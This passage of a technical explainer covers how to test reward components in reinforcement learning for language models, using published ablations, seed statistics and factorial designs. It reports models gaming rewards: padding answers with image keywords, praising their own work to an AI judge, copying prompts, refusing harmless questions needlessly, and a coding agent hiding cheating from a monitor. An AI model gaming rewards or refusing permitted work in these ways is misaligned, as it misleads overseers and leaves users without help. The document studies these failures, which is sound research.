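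Later research has found only partial ways to limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues reduced overoptimisation with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all predict the same quality. Training used the lowest prediction, or reduced the reward where the models disagreed. This method is harder to apply to a blend of models that predict different qualities. If two helpfulness models disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, but a helpfulness model and a safety model may disagree because the response is both helpful and unsafe.

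Overoptimisation can also begin before training has gone through the data once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this happening in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

### Visual evidence as an extra reward

A team that finds an exploit will often add a component to stop it, but the new component may be exploitable too. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three rewards:

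- The *outcome-only* reward gives points for refusing risky questions and answering harmless ones.
- The *answer-aware* reward changes the size of those points and adds up to 3 more for using the words of a reference answer.
- The *evidence-aware* reward adds a bonus for naming things in the image and a penalty for words that appear neither in the reference answer nor in a list of the image's contents.

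A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how often the trained models' responses were hacks, such as needless refusals or generic answers. The table gives the rates on questions with a clear risk label.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
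| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding word matching to the outcome-only reward shows one flawed component restraining another. Under the outcome-only reward, ignoring length, a model unsure about a question earns more by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one third. Training with this reward worsened the smallest model's answers by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. With word matching added, they improved by 0.21 points.

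Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusals at this step. But that change alone would have moved the threshold only from 33% to 36%, so the word matching probably caused most of the shift. Word matching is a crude test of an answer, but a refusal is unlikely to pass it when the reference answers the question.

Adding the evidence terms then raised the hacking rate at every size. The formulas suggest how a model could exploit these terms. For example, a response might have 20 content words, 5 of which have no support in the reference or the image. The list for the image might have 19 one-word entries, which is about the average length, and the response might mention none of them. If the model adds all 19, it gains a bonus of 0.75 and loses 0.19 for the extra length. The penalty for unsupported words, which is meant to discourage invention, also falls by about 0.19, because it depends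 on their share of the response, which drops from 5 in 20 to 5 in 39. The response gains about 0.75 points overall, even though it still contains all five unsupported words.

The increases in hacking are small, amounting to about seven responses on a 320-question test for the smallest model. But hacking increased at all four model sizes, and when the data included questions of unclear risk, the smallest model's rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. These results are moderate evidence that the new component did harm.

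Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported the response. Adding this component lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the verifier is.

That may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the verifier's effect. The keyword check was for safety questions, while the model judge was for questions about charts. The formula also changed, from a separate bonus and penalty to a single score. The same model judged responses during and after training, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the result in their survey, say more cautiously that the "corresponding intervention" helped in a setting with a model as judge.

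In another example of this problem from their survey, Sun and Kazakov rewarded a model for including facts retrieved from a knowledge graph in its answers. The model could collect the reward by making one call, copying an item from the result and stopping. Yao and colleagues summarise work on image generators by Hong and colleagues, who found that rewards for beauty and for consistency with the prompt could each be exploited, and that combining several rewards solved only part of the problem.

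### Components that change between runs

Restraints also change over longer periods, because developers revise their rewards after seeing what a policy has learned. A test from an earlier run may then apply to a component that is no longer in use.

*Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, describes such a revision. In preliminary runs, an AI judge scored open-ended answers, and the model learned to praise its own work. In one response, it claimed to provide "complete, self-contained evidence" of what the image showed. The developers added strict guidelines to the judge's instructions, including a penalty for self-praise, and report that this was enough to stop it. The component was still a judge's score for answer quality, but testing the first version would give little information about the second.

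Developers may also retrain a reward model on the latest policy's responses so that it learns to recognise the exploits the policy has found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining with new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Wolf and colleagues that a refreshed reward model can help, but recovery also depends on how developers manage the policy and its training history.

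Retraining the feedback reward on a blended policy's responses can leave it dependent on the main reward. If the main reward has almost eliminated flattery, the new training data will contain few flattering responses, so the feedback reward may never learn to give them low scores. It could look safe for as long as the main reward stays strong and fail once someone lowers the main reward's weight.

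Weights also change between runs, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts, because of overoptimisation. When they trained for three times as long as in their tuning runs, their method of adjusting the weights during training was more stable than the fixed weights.

Removing a component doesn't necessarily remove its effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins across several generations. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI linked the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem.

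The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, however, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the behavior transferred to responses without the instructions, which fits the interaction through shared network weights described earlier.

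The rewarded responses also affected later training, because developers reuse some of a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

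OpenAI has not published a run that differs only in this reward, so the size of its effect on GPT-5.5 is unknown. The case does show how a leave-one-out run can miss part of a reward's effect. If earlier rollouts have already shaped the examples that a model learns from before reinforcement learning, leaving the reward out of the next run removes only its new influence, while the starting policy retains the old influence.

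## Choosing a test that can answer the question

Every test of a component compares particular policies, so a team should first check that its decision is a choice between those policies.

### What each run estimates

The earlier example with three possible responses gives the share of safe, useful answers for all four combinations of a helpfulness reward and a safety reward.

| | Without safety reward | With safety reward | Effect of safety reward |
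|---|---|---|---|
| Without helpfulness reward | 5.0% | 10.9% | +5.9 |
| With helpfulness reward | 7.3% | 34.5% | +27.2 |
| Effect of helpfulness reward | +2.3 | +23.6 | Interaction: 21.3 |

A single-component run for helpfulness compares the two shares in the left column, and a leave-one-out run compares the two in the right column. If the team will certainly keep its safety reward, the left column covers a choice the team doesn't have to make.

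Averaging the two results gives 13.0 points for helpfulness, and the same calculation gives 16.5 for safety. These averages add up to the whole gain of 29.5, but no decision the team could make would change the share by 13.0 points.

Leave-one-out runs can also mislead. Suppose two reward models penalise dangerous advice, and in the idealised setting each divides the odds of such advice by 10. The rate of dangerous advice is then 10% with neither model, 1.1% with one and 0.1% with both. Removing either model raises the rate by only about one percentage point, so a team might conclude from two leave-one-out runs that it needs neither, but removing both would bring the rate back to 10%.

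With more than two components, the gap between a component's leave-one-out result and its single-component result is the sum of all the interactions that involve it. In a blend of four, each component is involved in three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. These can cancel, so the two results can match even when the component is not separable from the others.

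### Sixteen combinations, or eight

A *full factorial design* trains a policy on every combination of components. Correctness, format, helpfulness and harmlessness give 16 combinations, including the one with no components, which is the untrained reference policy. The design can estimate every interaction, but each extra component doubles the number of runs.

A *half-fraction* trains only eight of the 16 combinations. With four components, the usual choice is the half with an even number of components turned on: none, all four, and the six pairs. Even if three-way and four-way interactions are zero, this design gives only the sum of the correctness–format interaction and the helpfulness–harmlessness interaction. If the sum is 6 points, either pair could be responsible, or both. These two pairs are among the most likely to interact. A verifier may need the right format to find an answer, and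 an answer that is both safe and useful needs both the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards.

The other half consists of the four single-component runs and the four leave-one-out runs. These eight runs give only the difference between the same two interactions, and adding the reference policy and the full blend does not separate them.

For a team adding one new component to three old ones, a different set of eight is more useful. The team trains on the three old components together and on each old component alone, each time with and without the new one. This gives four contributions of the new component, one of which is the leave-one-out result. Together they identify the new component's interaction with each old one, provided there are no interactions among three or more components. The design cannot separate the old components' own effects from their interactions with each other, but the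 team may not need to know those.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Two training runs with identical rewards and data can end with different policies, because the random seed may change the prompt order and which rollouts the policy samples. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and the team trains three seeds for each combination, or *cell*. The standard error of a cell's mean is then 2/√3, or about 1.2 points.

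A leave-one-out comparison subtracts one cell mean from another, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 1.6 points. An interaction combines four cell means, so its standard error is twice that of a single mean, or 2.3 points. (If one cell is the reference policy, which has no training noise, the interaction's standard error is 2.0.)

A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.6 points for a leave-one-out comparison and 6.5 points for an interaction. The invented interaction of 21.3 points would be easy to detect, but only one of the eight interactions in the tool-calling experiments by Ahmadi and colleagues was larger than 6.5 points. Detecting an interaction of 3 points with the same 80% chance would take 14 seeds per cell, or 56 runs.

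A factorial design uses runs more efficiently because each run helps to estimate every effect. With one seed for each of 16 trained combinations, a component's average effect is estimated by comparing eight runs with the other eight, which gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Each of the six pairwise interactions has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 points when 12 runs are used to estimate a single interaction. But these effects are averages over all 16 combinations, most of which the team would never use.

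A standard deviation of 2 points across seeds is a reasonable planning figure, but the actual value varies widely. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of visual models that use tools, repeated a GRPO run with three seeds. For one starting model, the standard deviation ranged from 0.75 to 3.36 points across five benchmarks, and was 1.08 when all the questions were pooled. *DAGent* (2026) reports values below 1.6 points on three benchmarks for research agents. Verma's figure of 16 seeds for a five-point difference assumes a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same formula gives only three seeds.

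The amount of noise also depends on which behaviour is measured. *QLPO* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, averaged 69.0% accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model, against 68.7% for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. That difference could easily be chance. Response length varied much more between seeds, with standard deviations of 830 and 1,076 tokens, but it also fell from 9,256 tokens with GRPO to 6,753 with QLPO. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, changing the seed moved scores more than any change to the data or recipe did. Yet the model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

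A team can often reduce noise by using the same seeds in both arms of a comparison. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a method called VEPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using three shared seeds. Scores for each method had a standard deviation of about half a point, but VEPO's lead varied much less, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Three pairs are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and sharing seeds won't help much if the reward soon makes the two runs diverge.

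A reward component can also change how much results vary. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions about images, and found that removing the reward for resolving ambiguity lowered performance and made the results more variable. The team should therefore estimate the variation separately in each arm instead of assuming it matches the full blend's.

### A check that needs no new training run

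A team that already has a policy trained on the blend can estimate the effect of a small weight change without retraining. It samples several responses to each prompt and scores them on every component and on the behaviour it cares about. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the behaviour and each component across the responses, then averages over prompts. By the formula in the second section, the average covariance divided by β is the rate at which the behaviour changes with the component's weight.

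In the three-response example, the covariance between safe useful answers and helpfulness under the blended policy is 0.083. The formula predicts that raising the helpfulness weight by 10% would increase safe useful answers by 1.9 points. The exact increase is 1.8. If the team had sampled from the reference policy instead, it would have predicted an increase of only 0.4 points.

The prediction is less accurate for large changes. Removing helpfulness altogether causes a loss of 23.6 points rather than the predicted 19.2, and removing safety causes a loss of 27.2 rather than the predicted 32.9. For the idealised policy, the team could correct this by reweighting the sampled responses. To remove helpfulness, it would divide the weight of each helpful response by 10 and recalculate the share of safe useful answers, which gives exactly 10.9%.

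Real policies stop well short of the idealised optimum, so the predicted effect sizes are unreliable. With R1's β of 0.001, dividing by β would give implausibly large effects, and reweighting would put almost all the weight on a few responses. GRPO also rescales the total reward, so raising one component's weight reduces the influence of the others. The signs and relative sizes of the covariances are more useful, although Lu and Jiang found that even the signs did little to predict some declines.

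A reward component can be necessary even when its covariance with a behaviour is near zero. If a harmlessness reward has removed every dangerous answer, all the sampled responses will have the same harmlessness score, and that score's covariance with any behaviour will be zero. The dangerous answers might return if the team removed the reward.

### Published leave-one-out tests

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models at IBM to call software tools over several steps. Their blended reward was a weighted sum of five components. They retrained Qwen3-4B for 350 steps with one component removed each time, and tested each resulting model on three benchmarks. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. The table shows how many points each removal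 changed the scores by.

| Component removed | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid calls | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| Coverage of the required steps | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Penalty for excess calls | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Correct tool names | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Correct argument values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the five losses | 16.0 | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Gain from training on all five | 10.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

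Removing the argument reward lowered the τ²-bench score by 4.2 points and raised the BFCL score by 1.6. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that without this reward the model makes tool calls more aggressively, which helps on BFCL. The BFCL result contradicts their statement that the reward consistently improves all three benchmarks. A team would keep or drop the component depending on which benchmark it looked at.

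If the components did not interact, the five losses would add up to the total gain. On BFCL their sum exceeds it by 5.8 points, but this is weak evidence that the components reinforce each other, because the sum counts the full blend's score five times and one lucky run of the full blend would inflate it considerably. With a standard deviation of 2 points and one run per cell, the excess would have a standard error of about 9 points.

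The paper reports no repeated runs. In another experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different model to generate the training data, and Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points. They describe the results of that experiment as within noise. By that standard, none of the changes in the table can be distinguished from noise.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) provides better evidence of interaction. Its research agent draws up a plan of searches and short reports, then follows it to write an answer. Separate stages of reinforcement learning train the planning and the answering. The reward for the plan has three components: one for covering the relevant topics, one for good searches and one for a well-connected structure. Removing each of these in turn lowered the score on DeepResearchBench by 5.5, 2.9 and 7.7 points.

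These losses add up to 16.1 points, but both stages of reinforcement learning together raised the score by only 5.5, from 36.3 to 41.8. If the losses were additive, removing all three planning rewards would leave a score of 25.7, more than 10 points below the model before reinforcement learning. That seems unlikely, since the planner would have had nothing to learn from without those rewards. Removing only the structure reward left a score of 34.1, which is also below the starting score, so the other two planning rewards may have done harm without it. Hussain and colleagues averaged their results over several seeds but do not report the spread.

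They also show why it matters which behaviour a test measures. One reward for the answering stage encouraged the agent to use its own short reports in the final answer. Removing it lowered the DeepResearchBench score by only 1.3 points, but the share of the reports' content that reached the final answer fell from 0.82 to 0.61.

A leave-one-out result can also depend on how a team measures a behaviour. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to analyse scientific arguments. One of the four rewards was for *faithfulness*, meaning consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Removing it raised accuracy from 84.75% to 99% at finding claims and from 71% to 99.5% at finding evidence, but lowered the F1 score for finding evidence from 43.2 to 33.3.

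About 98% of the sentences in the evidence dataset are irrelevant. A model that labeled every sentence irrelevant would get exactly these two scores if 99.5% of the test items were irrelevant and F1 was averaged over the three possible labels. The higher accuracy therefore probably came from labeling every sentence irrelevant. The missing faithfulness reward may not be the cause, because in another of the paper's comparisons, a 1B model trained with reinforcement learning got the same two scores, apparently with all four rewards. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward, citing earlier work on unfaithful reasoning instead of their own scores.

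### Adding components one at a time

Other researchers start with one reward and add the rest in sequence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, trained four models to analyse a mathematics problem, plan a solution and then carry it out. They started with a reward for the answer, then added a penalty for doing calculations during the analysis and a reward for plans that followed the analysis. They used a format reward throughout.

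Wang and Zhang's table has four rows for each model and covers five benchmarks with two measures each. Of the 120 steps from one row to the next, 117 raised a score and three left it unchanged. They conclude that the components are "complementary rather than redundant". The consistent results across four models support the view that reward components can work together, but many of the steps are smaller than half a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

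The description of the table is also puzzling. If the format reward was always present and each row added one component to the previous one, the third row already used the complete reward. Yet its scores differ from the full method's scores in the fourth row, by 3.3 points on AIME for Qwen3-4B. The difference would then come from chance or an unreported change. Alternatively, the two middle rows may each add one component to the starting reward, which would make the table a two-by-two design. In that case, the interaction on MATH-500 was −1.6 points for Qwen3-4B and between −0.4 and 0 for the other models, so the two components would be nearly separable. The paper's text fits the cumulative reading better.

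Steady improvement would not show that the rewards have separable effects. In the three-response example, the share of safe useful answers rises at every step whichever reward comes first, even though the rewards interact strongly.

Whether a component looks useful can depend on the order in which components are added. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to replace unimportant reasoning steps with a short marker.

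| Rewards | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 88.17% | 3,704 |
| Correctness and share of steps skipped | 51.00% | 4,083 |
| The same, with a penalty for too many skips | 85.00% | 2,694 |
| The same, with a length reward | 85.00% | 2,439 |

When only correctness and skipping were rewarded, the model filled its responses with skip markers, which made them longer and less accurate. A team that stopped there would have rejected the skipping reward. With the penalty added, responses were 27% shorter than before training, and accuracy was about three points lower. The comparison did not include a run that rewarded only correctness, so we do not know how much of either change came from the skipping reward.

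No published study appears to have trained a language model on every combination of three or more reward components. For two components, Ahmadi and colleagues tested all four combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses nearly the same design, comparing training on a reward for correct parts, a reward for correct structure, and both. It reports that the combination was consistently the most accurate, but calculating the interaction also requires the score with neither reward.

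### What a team can learn from one component

A team can answer questions that concern only the scoring rule without training on the full blend, or without training at all. For the bleach question, the team can run the correctness verifier on answers such as "100 ml", "0.1 litres" and "20 ml" and check that the verifier accepts only the first two. If it rejects "0.1 litres", no other reward component will correct the error.

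Scoring a few hundred sampled responses also shows the component's range, how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt, and the share of prompts on which every response gets the same score. The team needs these figures to choose a weight and a normalisation method, and should measure them again on a policy trained on the blend.

A single-component run can also expose an exploit, because no other reward counteracts it. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trained a model to play patients with substance use disorder. Its rewards included word overlap with the counsellor's question and with a description of the patient's thinking, both of which were in the prompt. When trained on only one of these rewards, the model got very high overlap scores by copying the prompt word for word.

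After such a result, the team should also check the blended policy for copying, although another component might suppress it. If no exploit appears in a single-component run, the blend may still have one, as with the coding agent that hides its cheating from a monitor.

### A procedure for choosing the test

1. **State the behaviour, the decision and the smallest effect that would change the decision.** "Does the harmlessness reward work?" is too vague. "Does adding it to our current blend reduce dangerous suggestions by at least two points?" specifies a comparison. If the question is only whether the scoring rule works, test the rule on prepared and sampled responses and stop there.

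2. **Read the rule that combines the scores.** If the component is part of a gate, a product or a constraint, or if its weight changes during training, do not rely on a single-component run. Use a comparison that keeps the planned rule in place.

3. **Compare samples from the reference policy and the latest blended policy.** A result from a single-component run may carry over if the blend is a plain sum, the component varies by a similar amount in both samples, and its covariance with the behaviour has the same sign and a similar size. The other components should also be nearly independent of it within each prompt. Even then, carry over the direction of the effect and treat its size as a rough guess. If the blended policy never produces the responses that the component is meant to prevent, this comparison cannot settle the question.

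4. **Use a leave-one-out comparison to decide whether to add or keep one component.** Train the current blend with and without it, using the same seeds, and choose the number of seeds from the effect size in step 1. At a standard deviation of 2 points, reliably detecting a two-point effect takes about 16 seeds per arm. Measure important behaviours that the component does not score, as well as the one it was built to improve. A smaller model costs less to train, but the results may not transfer, since Lu and Jiang found that the same rewards interfered on some starting models and not on others.

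5. **Train all four combinations if the decision involves two components.** This applies when the team is thinking of removing both, or wants to know whether one depends on the other. The rest of the blend should be present in all four runs. Removing components one at a time could miss the problem with the two redundant safety models.

6. **Test the full blend before approving a model for release.** A leave-one-out run estimates how much a component changes the rate of dangerous suggestions, but a release decision depends on the rate itself. The test should use the planned starting model, weights, prompts and length of training, because all of these can change how the components interact. It is also necessary when several components change together, and it must measure the behaviour at issue, which OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not.
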